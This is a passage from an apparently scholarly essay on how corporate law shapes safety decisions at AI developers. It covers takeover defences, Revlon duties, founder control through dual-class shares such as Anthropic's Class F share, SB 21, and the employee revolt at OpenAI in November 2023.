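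Bebchuk and colleagues are right that *Revlon* did not force Twitter's board to start selling. But Gadinis is probably right about his hypothetical board, because directors who think an offer exceeds the company's value cannot honestly call it inadequate, and after the craigslist ruling they cannot justify refusing it by citing a corporate culture that does nothing for shareholders. They could still refuse if they believed their own plan would eventually make the shares worth more than $54.20 each.

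The study's main finding is that the directors used their bargaining power to benefit shareholders and executives rather than employees. Shareholders other than Musk gained about $10.3 billion from the premium, and the four top executives received about $215 million from their shares, severance and other awards. The agreement gave employees no extra protection against layoffs and prevented Twitter from promising them extra severance before the sale closed. Musk dismissed about half of the 7,500 employees within days of taking over, and only about 1,800 remained by the following February.

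Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that paying $50,000 to each of the 3,700 people laid off in the first round would have cost $185 million, or 1.8% of the other shareholders' gain. Shareholders approved the sale with 98.6% in favour, so this small a reduction in their gain would hardly have endangered the vote. No rival bidder was offering a similar price. Twitter's directors also did not ask for a commitment to keep the company's policies on hateful conduct or civic integrity.

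This is evidence against Blair and Stout's team-production theory, which predicts that boards will protect the groups that helped build the company. Hinks (2023) reports in *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale 'overstated'* that other experts thought the study made too much of one sale. A commentary on JD Supra called the result unsurprising, since Delaware law lets directors consider other groups only within limits. One company is a small sample, but Bebchuk and his co-authors had found the same pattern in two earlier studies, each covering more than 100 acquisitions, including many under state statutes that let boards weigh other groups' interests. The legal explanation is also incomplete, because Twitter's board could have asked for modest protections before it agreed to sell.

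### A careless rival's offer

Suppose an ordinary Delaware corporation develops AI models and has no controlling shareholder. Its billion shares trade at $100 each. A rival that releases models with little testing offers $150 a share in cash, a total premium of $50 billion, and plans to close the developer's safety team.

| Step | What the law requires of the directors | Whether safety can count |
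| --- | --- | --- |
| First refusal | An honest and informed decision | Yes, if it affects the company's value or the risk that the deal fails |
| Poison pill | Proof of a threat and a proportionate response | Yes, on the same condition, but the directors must prove it |
| Proxy fight | No unreasonable interference with the vote | Yes, and shareholders may give it any weight they like |
| Decision to sell | The best value reasonably available | Only if it affects the price or the chance of completion |

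The directors can easily defend the first refusal if they honestly value the company at $170 a share. They can count the commercial benefits of careful testing toward that figure, but not public safety for its own sake.

If they value the company at only $130, the offer looks better than independence. But regulators might block the purchase after a long review, and safety researchers might resign in the meantime. Suppose the shares would then be worth $80. If the chance of failure is 40%, the offer is worth

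0.6 × $150 + 0.4 × $80 = $122

The directors could reasonably refuse, since the offer is worth $122, which is less than $130. If the chance of failure were 20%, the offer would be worth $136, and they would need another reason to refuse. The two options are worth the same when the chance of failure is about 29%. The directors can count the damage that resignations would do to the company if the deal collapsed. Harm that the rival might do with the models after completing the purchase is not part of this calculation, because the shareholders would already have been paid.

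The board then adopts a poison pill that takes effect if the rival acquires 15% of the shares. The threshold should cause little trouble, because Delaware courts have upheld pills with thresholds of 20% and even 4.99%, as Voss notes. The board's reasons will matter more. The directors should obtain independent valuations, study the deal's risks and reconsider when the offer changes. If they conclude that $150 is more than the company will ever be worth but keep the pill because the rival is dangerous, a court that followed the craigslist ruling would probably cancel the pill.

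The rival's next move would be a proxy fight, in which it asks shareholders to replace the directors with its own candidates. If every seat is up for election each year, one victory would give the candidates control of the board and the power to remove the pill. With a staggered board, the rival would usually have to win at two annual meetings.

The directors may campaign openly on safety, but they may not manipulate the vote. FindLaw's *Recent Developments In Judicial Review of Interference With Stockholder Franchise* discusses *Chesapeake Corp. v. Shore* (2000), in which a packaging company's board, during a takeover fight, raised the number of votes shareholders needed to change the bylaws. The Court of Chancery struck down the increase.

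Even if the rival's candidates win, they owe their duties to the developer and its shareholders, not to the rival. Air Products' nominees won three seats on Airgas's board, but after studying Air Products' offer, they agreed with the other directors that it was too low.

Now suppose that the directors decide to sell. The rival raises its offer to $160, and a more careful developer offers $155 and promises to keep the safety team. The board may not choose the lower bid just because it is safer for the public. But if the rival's purchase has a 70% chance of getting past regulators and the careful developer's has a 95% chance, the bids are worth

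- rival: 0.7 × $160 + 0.3 × $80 = $136
- careful developer: 0.95 × $155 + 0.05 × $80 = $151.25

The lower bid is then the better one for shareholders. Faegre Drinker says the factors directors must weigh include the risk that a deal will not close, the bidder's background and the effect of its plans on shareholders' interests. The directors need evidence for their percentages, and they must treat the bidders fairly. In a 1989 case about the publisher Macmillan, the Delaware Supreme Court objected after the chief executive secretly told one bidder about the other's offer. A director who leaked the rival's bid to help the careful developer would invite the same objection.

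The board could also ask the rival for safety commitments. It has the most bargaining power before it agrees to sell, when it can still refuse. Enforcing the commitments would be harder than obtaining them. Under Twitter's agreement, employees who stayed were to keep their base pay and receive comparable benefits for a year, but they had no right to enforce the promise. An AI company's new owner could likewise abandon a promise to test models unless the contract let someone else, such as a charity or an independent evaluator, enforce it. If the contract also restricted changes to the business before closing, the developer might need the rival's permission to pause training.

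If the directors instead recommended the careful developer only to benefit the public, the rival could ask a court to intervene before the shareholders voted, as Perelman did at Revlon. If nobody did so, and shareholders approved the lower price after learning the directors' real reason, *Corwin* would make a later claim for damages very hard to win. Shareholders can therefore accept a lower price for the sake of safety even when the directors may not make that choice.

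### Shares instead of cash, or a founder who refuses

The analysis changes if the rival offers its own shares, also worth $150 for each of the developer's shares. If scattered investors own the rival, as they do Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, the merger is not a sale of control under the *Time* decision. The business judgment rule would ordinarily protect the directors' decision to accept the offer. It would also protect a decision to merge with a safer partner for less, if the directors expected that combined company to do better.

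Directors can consider safety more easily here because the developer's shareholders would own part of the merged company. If its models caused a disaster, their shares would lose value. The directors could value shares nominally worth $150 at $120 to account for that risk.

An all-share merger with Meta or SpaceX would be a sale of control under the *QVC* decision, because Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk would control the combined company. The directors would have to seek the best value, but could account for risk when valuing the buyer's shares. It is harder to predict whether this duty applies to deals that mix cash and shares. In 2011 the Court of Chancery thought that a payment half in cash probably required the directors to seek the best price.

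A hostile bid fails if a founder holds 55% of the developer's votes and will not sell. The rival cannot win a proxy fight, so the board has little need for a poison pill. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Bershad v. Curtiss-Wright* (1987) that even a majority shareholder has no duty to sell shares just because a sale would profit the minority. The founder may therefore refuse to sell because the rival is dangerous, even without a business reason, but a reckless founder could also reject a more careful buyer.

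### The 2025 bid for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later and said OpenAI was not for sale. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, had also chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought that company.

The nonprofit had no shareholders for whom its directors had to get the highest price. The directors' duty was to its charitable mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, so they could refuse a bid they thought generous if they believed a sale would harm that mission. If they had decided to sell, however, they could not have accepted less than a fair price. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charitable assets, could have objected.

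An ordinary board might also have called Musk's offer for OpenAI inadequate, because investors were then discussing a valuation of well over $200 billion. Musk was also suing OpenAI and ran a competing developer, which could have given any board another reason to refuse. The contrast with Twitter therefore does not show that the nonprofit form changed the result.

The bid may have mattered more to OpenAI's restructuring, because it gave the attorneys general a figure to compare with what the nonprofit would receive for giving up some of its rights. In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion. The company's directors may weigh its mission against shareholders' returns even in a sale, and a buyer would still have to deal with the foundation's power to choose those directors.

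### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

A large company can obtain much of an AI developer's value without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection AI's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the company's staff, and paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Google made similar deals with Character.AI in 2024, for about $2.7 billion, and with the coding start-up Windsurf in 2025, for about $2.4 billion. All three companies continued to exist under new leaders.

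These deals largely avoid the rules on takeovers. The buyer acquires no votes, so it does not trigger a poison pill or gain control of the original company, as Redstone would have gained control of Paramount. Delaware requires a shareholder vote on a sale of substantially all of a company's assets, but a company that grants a non-exclusive licence still owns its technology. A court would therefore start with the business judgment rule when reviewing the board's decision.

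Shareholders can still challenge a deal of this kind. *Revlon* also applies when a company breaks itself up, and shareholders could argue that a company does so when it licenses its technology and loses nearly everyone who understands it. That argument might fail, because Delaware courts often respect the legal form that a company chooses. A conflict of interest is a stronger ground for a lawsuit. Founders who negotiate the licence fee while the buyer is offering them jobs may accept less for the company in return for more for themselves, and a court could then require proof that the deal was entirely fair. If shareholders never voted on the deal, the directors could not rely on *Corwin*.

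Competition authorities can also treat a deal as a merger when it isn't structured as one. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did so in 2024 with Microsoft's Inflection deal, which it then cleared.

If a company stays in business after such a deal, its board has more freedom to consider safety than the board of a company sold for cash. The board could license the company's models to the more careful of two companies for a lower fee if it expected this to protect its own company's reputation or reduce its legal risk. That reasoning is much weaker if the deal leaves the company as little more than a shell.

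The careless rival in the earlier example might not need the board's agreement. It could withdraw its bid and recruit the developer's researchers directly. The $50 billion premium it was willing to pay would be enough to offer 500 of them $100 million each, and a poison pill would not stop them from leaving.

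## Founder control and the duties of controlling shareholders

A founder who holds most of the votes can refuse a hostile bid, replace directors and ignore a falling share price. Founders have this power at several of the largest AI developers, so those companies' restraint may depend more on a few people's opinions than on directors' duties. Delaware law limits controlling shareholders mainly to stop them from enriching themselves at other investors' expense.

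### How founders keep control

Most founders use dual-class shares. They keep a class that usually carries ten votes per share and sell the public a class that carries one. At that ratio, founders who own a fraction x of all the shares have a majority of the votes when 10x > 1 − x, so they need slightly more than one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%.

| Company | Founders | Share of votes | Source of control |
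| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% in 2025 | Shares with ten votes each; he owns less than 14% of the company |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% together | Shares with ten votes each |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82.4% after the June 2026 offering | Shares with extra votes |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | One special share |

Zuckerberg's extra votes generally disappear when he sells or gives away the shares that carry them. Facebook planned to issue non-voting stock to avoid this, but abandoned the plan. Anthropic's founders solved the same problem by separating their votes from their wealth altogether.

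### Anthropic's Class F share

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, a day after the company priced its initial sale of 980 million Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The buyers cannot outvote the founders, and Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the buyers' votes would generally not change the result.

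Anthropic's Class F share is a single share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new share issues cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

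Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. The seven founders therefore own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' power over the board. Ortutay reports that the trust alone elects three of the seven directors, while shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders are likely to control the committee.

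Suppose the trust's three directors want to withhold a model and the founders' three want to release it. The seventh director would decide, and neither side could be sure of that vote. If the founders and the trust both wanted to withhold the model, outside investors could not elect a director to oppose them. But if the founders were too divided to use the Class F share, investors would in effect choose three directors.

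Law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders could overrule the trust with employees' support. Investors also have some power to remove trustees. But the trust's share does not expire, so its influence should grow if enough founders leave for the Class F share to lapse.

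### Who counts as a controlling shareholder

Ordinary shareholders owe each other no fiduciary duties, but controlling shareholders sometimes do. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026) summarises how judges identified controlling shareholders before the legislature intervened. Judges presumed that a shareholder with more than half the votes was a controller. A shareholder with fewer votes could be a controller if it actually dominated the company's business or a particular deal, but this was hard to prove.

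Two cases about technology founders show how hard it can be to decide whether a minority shareholder controls a company. Larry Ellison owned about 28% of Oracle when it bought NetSuite, a software company in which he held an even larger stake. He stayed out of Oracle's negotiations, and in 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that he had not controlled Oracle. A year earlier, the Court of Chancery had decided that Elon Musk, with 21.9% of the votes, controlled Tesla at least for the purpose of setting his own pay.

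In March 2025 Delaware's legislature replaced this approach with a statutory definition in a law known as SB 21. A shareholder is now a controller only if it meets one of three tests:

- It has a majority of the votes in the election of directors.
- It has the right to choose directors who make up a majority of the board.
- It has at least a third of the votes and the power to manage the company, which together give it as much power as a majority holder.

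Zuckerberg easily meets the first test. Page and Brin each have less than a third of Alphabet's votes, so neither is a controller on his own. They would count as a "control group" only if they had an agreement or understanding to act together, even though together they have enough votes to decide any election.

Anthropic is harder to classify. The founders' company has a majority of the general vote but cannot choose most of the directors alone. The trust has a special right to elect directors, but it needs consent for the fourth seat, which would give it a majority of the board. A court would probably treat the founders' company as a controller, though SB 21 was likely not written with this structure in mind.

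### What a controller may do with its votes

Controlling shareholders, like other shareholders, may generally vote in their own interest. The Court of Chancery considered the limits of this freedom in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (Laster, 2024).

Sears Hometown had one chain of stores that was losing money and another that had just become profitable. A committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the first chain and keep the second, and valued the result at up to $9.58 a share. Eddie Lampert, the company's controlling shareholder, thought the plan would destroy value. He used his votes to change the bylaws to make the board approve the liquidation twice, at least thirty business days apart. He also removed two of the committee's members.

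Minority shareholders sued. Vice Chancellor Laster held that directors must try to promote the company's interests, while a controller using its votes need only avoid harming the company or its minority shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Because Lampert had intruded on the board's role, Laster applied enhanced scrutiny, which required Lampert to show a proper aim and reasonable means. Lampert met this test because he had sincerely and correctly believed that the committee was overlooking large liabilities.

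Lampert then bought out the minority, and that deal had to be entirely fair. Laster found that Lampert had paid too little and ordered him to pay another $1.78 a share, about $18.3 million in total, even though Lampert honestly believed the price was fair.

A founder could use the same tactic to slow down an AI company. Suppose the directors plan to release a model, and a founder with 60% of the votes changes the bylaws to require two board votes six weeks apart. She has a good defence if she believes that an accident could ruin the company. But if she testifies that the release would make shareholders richer and that she blocked it only to protect the public, she nearly admits that she harmed the company intentionally. She would be safer refusing to sell her shares to a reckless buyer, which she may do without a business reason.

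Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* notes that Laster did not decide which standard applies when a controller changes the rules on a "clear day", with no immediate threat. A founder who adopted the two-vote rule years before any dispute might therefore receive more deference. SB 21 has also reduced the risk to controllers, who no longer owe damages for mere carelessness.

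### Deals between a company and its controller

Courts are much stricter when a controller is on both sides of a deal. For instance, Zuckerberg might privately own an AI start-up and want Meta to buy it. Meta's directors would negotiate with the man who could replace them, and other shareholders could not outvote him. Delaware courts have traditionally required a controller in this position to prove the deal's entire fairness.

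In cases from 1985 and 1994, the Delaware Supreme Court held that approval of the deal by a majority of the minority shareholders, or by an independent committee of directors, would shift the burden of proof from the controller to the plaintiff. But the fairness standard still applied, so most suits survived a motion to dismiss and became expensive.

The court offered a better incentive in *Kahn v. M & F Worldwide* (2014), usually known as MFW. If a controller buying out the minority shareholders accepted both committee approval and a minority vote from the start, the business judgment rule would apply. The committee had to be independent, choose its own advisers, negotiate carefully and be free to refuse. The minority's vote had to be informed and uncoerced.

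In 2024 the court extended this approach to every deal in which a controller receives a special benefit. The case concerned the separation of Match Group, the dating-app company, from its controlling shareholder. Vinson & Elkins' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds MFW Requires Entirely Independent Committee* explains that one of the three committee members was not independent, which was enough for the deal to lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

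### Musk's pay and SB 21

The Tesla pay case created much of the political pressure for a change. In 2018 Tesla's board gave Musk stock options that later became worth about $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued. In January 2024 the Court of Chancery held that Musk had controlled the pay negotiations and had not proved that the award was fair, so it cancelled the whole award. Musk told other companies to leave Delaware, and Tesla moved to Texas that June.

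SB 21 made Delaware more attractive to controllers. For most deals, it requires only one of the two protections.

| Type of deal | Needed to avoid a fairness review after *Match* (2024) | Needed after SB 21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controller buys out all the other shareholders | Committee and minority vote | Committee and minority vote |
| Any other deal with the controller, such as buying its start-up | Committee and minority vote | Committee or minority vote |

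The committee must have at least two members, each judged disinterested by the board. If a court later disagrees about one member, the approval can still stand as long as a majority of the committee's disinterested members voted for it. Under SB 21, courts also presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board has found the director independent under stock-exchange rules. In the Zuckerberg example, a properly run committee could now protect the purchase from damages and an injunction, even if other shareholders never voted on it.

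Committee approval protects shareholders less when a founder holds most of the votes, because the founder elected the committee's members and can decline to re-elect them. A vote by the minority shareholders doesn't have that problem, but SB 21 lets the controller choose which of the two protections to use.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the energy company Clearway, challenged SB 21. Clearway had agreed to buy an interest in an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $107 million, and eventually paid $117 million. A committee had approved the deal, but the minority shareholders had not voted on it. Rutledge argued that the law unconstitutionally took power away from the Court of Chancery and cancelled claims that shareholders already had.

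On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The legislature had changed the rules without removing the Court of Chancery's jurisdiction, because the court could still hear claims for breach of duty and decide whether a deal met the new conditions. The law could also cover earlier deals, except those already in litigation by 17 February 2025. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) places the ruling among several recent steps that protect Delaware's reputation as a good home for business.

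The pay case ended on 19 December 2025, when the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award because cancelling it would have left him unpaid for six years of work. O'Connell (2025), in *Current Month (December 2025)*, quotes the court's statement that its members had "varying views on the liability determination". According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the court did not decide whether the award was fair or whether a second shareholder vote had made it valid.

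The Delaware Supreme Court also did not decide whether Musk controlled Tesla, as Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package* points out. The case is therefore poor authority for the idea that a famous founder can control a company with a fifth of its votes. For Delaware companies, SB 21 now rules that out by requiring a founder to hold at least a third of the votes to count as controlling the company, unless the founder has a right to choose most of the board.

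### Texas law and SpaceX's charter

SpaceX's shareholders have even less protection than Meta's. Texas courts have generally not held that controlling shareholders owe the minority a broad fiduciary duty. In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court refused to create a general claim for the oppression of minority shareholders. Musk still owes duties as SpaceX's chief executive, because Texas law imposes them on directors and officers, but his votes as a shareholder are harder to challenge.

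Texas's 2025 statute also makes derivative suits difficult, because it lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before suing and requires proof of serious wrongdoing. Tesla adopted the maximum threshold of 3% within days of the law's passage.

Ownership thresholds don't apply to direct suits, such as a claim that a merger paid shareholders too little or that a prospectus misled them. SpaceX restricts these suits through a novel framework, described in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*, that sends shareholder disputes to arbitration or the Texas Business Court and forbids class actions. Until September 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission had discouraged companies from going public with mandatory arbitration clauses. An amendment to Delaware law that year effectively prevents companies incorporated there from using them for such claims.

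The ban on class actions may matter most to small investors. If a misleading statement costs someone $500, it isn't worth hiring a lawyer to recover it. In a class action, one lawyer can represent a million people with the same loss and seek $500 million. Without a class action, most of them will probably do nothing. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 expect challenges to the framework and warn that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations if many investors file claims.

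### Musk on both sides of the table

When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, Musk controlled both companies. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. If xAI had been worth only $150 billion, the combined company would have been worth $1,150 billion, and that fifth would have been worth $230 billion. SpaceX's investors other than Musk would have borne part of the $80 billion overpayment to xAI's shareholders.

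A controller who owns a larger share of the seller than of the buyer gains when the buyer overpays. If he owns 40% of the buyer and 50% of the seller, an $80 billion overpayment costs him $32 billion as an owner of the buyer and brings him $40 billion as an owner of the seller, so he gains $8 billion.

Delaware courts had already examined a similar deal. In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar-panel company whose largest shareholder was Musk. The Court of Chancery criticised his involvement in the negotiations but found the deal entirely fair, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2023. But Musk had to go through a full trial to win, because the fairness standard applied.

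Tesla and SpaceX are considering a deal. On 20 October 2026 Musk said that a merger would be "a good idea" and that both companies had formed special committees at shareholders' request (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). According to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*, SpaceX's committee is evaluating a combination, while Tesla's is exploring a deeper relationship with SpaceX. Neither company had announced terms by 8 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms*).

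Musk complained that the merger talks between Tesla and SpaceX were "an odd kabuki dance" because he could not take part (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger*). The committees exist to keep him out, but they are only partly effective when he has publicly told both of them which outcome he prefers, especially at SpaceX, where he can replace the directors. Both companies are incorporated in Texas, so Delaware's rules do not bind them. Texas lets a company ask the state's Business Court to confirm in advance that a committee is independent, which could discourage later lawsuits.

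The committees' job is to protect investors from an unfair deal. They have no duty to ask whether SpaceX's Grok models would be safer inside a larger company.

### Whether founder control helps restraint

The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani make the best argument for founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They reject the assumption that controllers mainly want to exploit other shareholders. They argue that many founders want control to pursue an "idiosyncratic vision", a strategy they sincerely expect to earn unusually high returns, though they cannot prove this to investors in advance. One of their examples is Henry Ford, who fell out with the backers of his early car companies and succeeded only after he had more control.

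Safety can be part of such a vision. A founder may believe that customers will eventually trust only the developer that tested most carefully, even if several slow years come first. Control gives her time to find out whether she is right, whereas investors in a company without a controller might replace the directors before then.

But control also protects a founder who wants to move fast from shareholder pressure. In 2022 Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value while Zuckerberg spent heavily on virtual reality, and the division responsible lost $13.7 billion that year. An investor published an open letter urging him to cut spending. Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people but continued the project. A founder who can withstand that much criticism could delay a model, or release one that his shareholders thought too dangerous.

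Critics of dual-class shares focus on the "wedge", the gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the equity. A founder with a small stake bears little of the cost of a bad decision. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) reply that Adolf Berle's warning about separating ownership from control concerned hired managers whom scattered shareholders could not supervise. They argue that a controlling founder can hold such managers to account. That is true, but it leaves open who can supervise the founder.

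A wide wedge between founders' control and their economic stake makes their personal values matter more, which can help or harm AI safety. If delay would reduce the developer's expected value by $5 billion, founders who owned 10% of it would bear $500 million of that loss. If they first gave away four-fifths of their shares, as Anthropic's founders have promised to do, they would bear only $100 million. That would make it cheaper for them to protect the public, but also to indulge a wish to build the most powerful model first.

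Financial returns cannot settle the question. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies that had gone public since 1980, those with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points.

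These figures suggest that investors have not usually suffered from founder control in its early years. They do not show that control caused the higher returns, because founders with the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. Three years is also a short period, since a founder may keep control for decades. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* that dual-class companies tend to start with higher valuations than similar companies but lose that advantage as they age. A company can also earn excellent returns for its shareholders while imposing serious risks on everyone else.

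Founders can also change their minds. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling on AI developers to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months, and he incorporated xAI that same month. He now controls SpaceX, so its shareholders could not force the company to pause training if he opposed it, or to resume if he ordered a pause.

### Whether a moral aim is a conflict of interest

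If a founder delays a model for moral reasons, a shareholder might argue that the founder has a conflict of interest because she is satisfying her conscience with other people's money. If that argument succeeds, the founder could have to prove that the delay was entirely fair, instead of the shareholder having to overcome the business judgment rule.

SB 21 provides some support for the argument because it covers any act that gives a controller a "financial or other benefit not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally". Delaware judges have also long recognised that motives other than money can corrupt a decision. In a 1989 case about the takeover of RJR Nabisco, William Allen, then chief judge of the Court of Chancery, included hatred, envy, revenge and pride among them.

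However, a moral aim alone probably does not count as a disqualifying benefit. Courts usually look for something the controller takes from the company at the minority's expense, and a founder who delays a model loses money on each share just as other investors do. craigslist's founders cared more about their community than about profit, but the court still reviewed their staggered board under the business judgment rule, partly because they made no money from it. A broader rule would also be unworkable. If a clear conscience were a disqualifying benefit, fame would be one too, and a founder who rushed out a model to become famous would face the same test.

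The result is different if the founder's cause receives something from the company.

| What the founder does | Special benefit? | Likely standard in Delaware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuades the board to delay a model | No, all shares lose equally | Business judgment rule |
| Changes the bylaws to stop the board from releasing it | No, but she intrudes on the board's role | Enhanced scrutiny |
| Has the company give free computing power to her own safety charity | Probably | Entire fairness, unless a committee or minority vote approves it |
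| Delays the model while owning part of a rival that will gain customers | Yes | Entire fairness, with the same exception |

In 2024 Tesla shareholders sued Elon Musk for founding xAI, alleging that he had diverted talent and resources from Tesla, which he had described as an AI company. If a founder with interests in two AI companies slowed one company's AI work for the sake of safety, a court would have good reason to doubt his explanation.

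Even without a conflict, the founder and the directors must act in good faith. Goshen and Hamdani define a vision as a strategy that the founder believes will be unusually profitable, so their theory does not help a founder who expects her caution to make shareholders permanently poorer. Her votes may make her impossible to remove, but if she is also a director or officer, she has the same duty as Microsoft's directors to pursue the company's interests.

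## Capital, competitors and employees as limits on restraint

A founder with most of the votes can ignore her shareholders, but she still needs money, computing power and staff. Some scholars think these needs limit restraint long before directors' duties do. The claim is hard to test at an ordinary corporation, where the law and the market both push directors towards profit. OpenAI in 2023 is a better test because its directors had no duty to make a profit.

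### OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI, so no shareholder could vote the directors out or sue them over lost profit. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do so.

Altman was back within five days. Microsoft, which had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and then to all of OpenAI's employees. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. Outside investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that they began to pull out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. Three of the four directors who had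 dismissed Altman gave up their seats.

The directors could legally have refused to leave. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". But if they had stayed, most of the staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, a corporation without a charitable mission, and the directors would have lost their influence over the technology.

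The crisis is strong evidence that employees and a business partner can overrule a board that has the law on its side, but weaker evidence about safety decisions. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded that the previous directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The employees also had motives besides money, including loyalty to Altman and anger that the board would not explain itself. A board that delayed one model and gave its reasons might not have faced the same revolt.

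### Amoral drift and superstakeholders

Hart and Zingales call the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time "amoral drift". Their explanation starts with a takeover bid. Suppose a bidder plans to raise a developer's profits by dropping its safety tests, and offers one small shareholder $400 more than her shares are worth. If the decision were hers alone, she would give up $5,000 to prevent the takeover. But if her shares have a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth only 5 cents to her, so she sells. If other shareholders reason the same way, the bid succeeds even though most of them would have preferred it to fail. Directors who foresee this may drop the tests themselves to keep bidders away. Their belief that the law requires them to maximise profit also pushes them to drop the tests.

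This theory does not fit OpenAI, which nobody could take over by buying shares from the public. Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in a 2023 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* then proposed a different mechanism. OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened their shareholders' power, but they had also given large financial stakes to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Besides voting, suing or selling as ordinary shareholders can, superstakeholders can withdraw labor or technology that the company cannot operate without.

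Shares also change what employees and suppliers want. A salaried engineer or a supplier awaiting payment usually prefers a stable company, because a bankrupt one pays neither. Shares make risk more attractive because they give their holders part of any large gain. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion in 2023 to $80 billion in February 2024, so a 0.01% stake would have grown from $2.9 million to $8 million. Start-ups have little choice but to pay in shares, because they have little cash and compete for scarce people. Gad Weiss, who has written about AI start-ups, pointed out that nothing in these companies' structures counterbalances employees and suppliers who hold shares.

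The chapter considers two remedies. Companies could make the number of shares employees receive depend on meeting safety goals, usually measured over three years. But safety is hard to measure, a board under pressure could set easy goals, and a disaster might come long after employees had received the shares. Alternatively, companies could pay employees in cash and raise the money by selling bonds that they need not repay if they meet their social goals. But few investors would buy enough of those bonds to finance a leading AI developer.

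Employees with shares do not always favour speed. In July 2026, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Sutskever also signed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says recruitment can encourage caution. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

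These examples weaken the idea that shares turn employees into simple profit-seekers. But an employee gives up very little by signing a statement addressed to the government, and Amodei is describing his own company's success. A better test would be whether employees stayed after their company unilaterally delayed a model and its share price fell.

### Money and computing power

OpenAI's history shows how the need for capital can change a company's legal form. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When these proved too small, it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. At the maximum cap, Microsoft's $13 billion could have earned $1.3 trillion. At the end of 2024, OpenAI said that donations and capped-profit investment could not cover the cost of building advanced AI. In October 2025, its business became a public benefit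 corporation with no cap on investors' profits.

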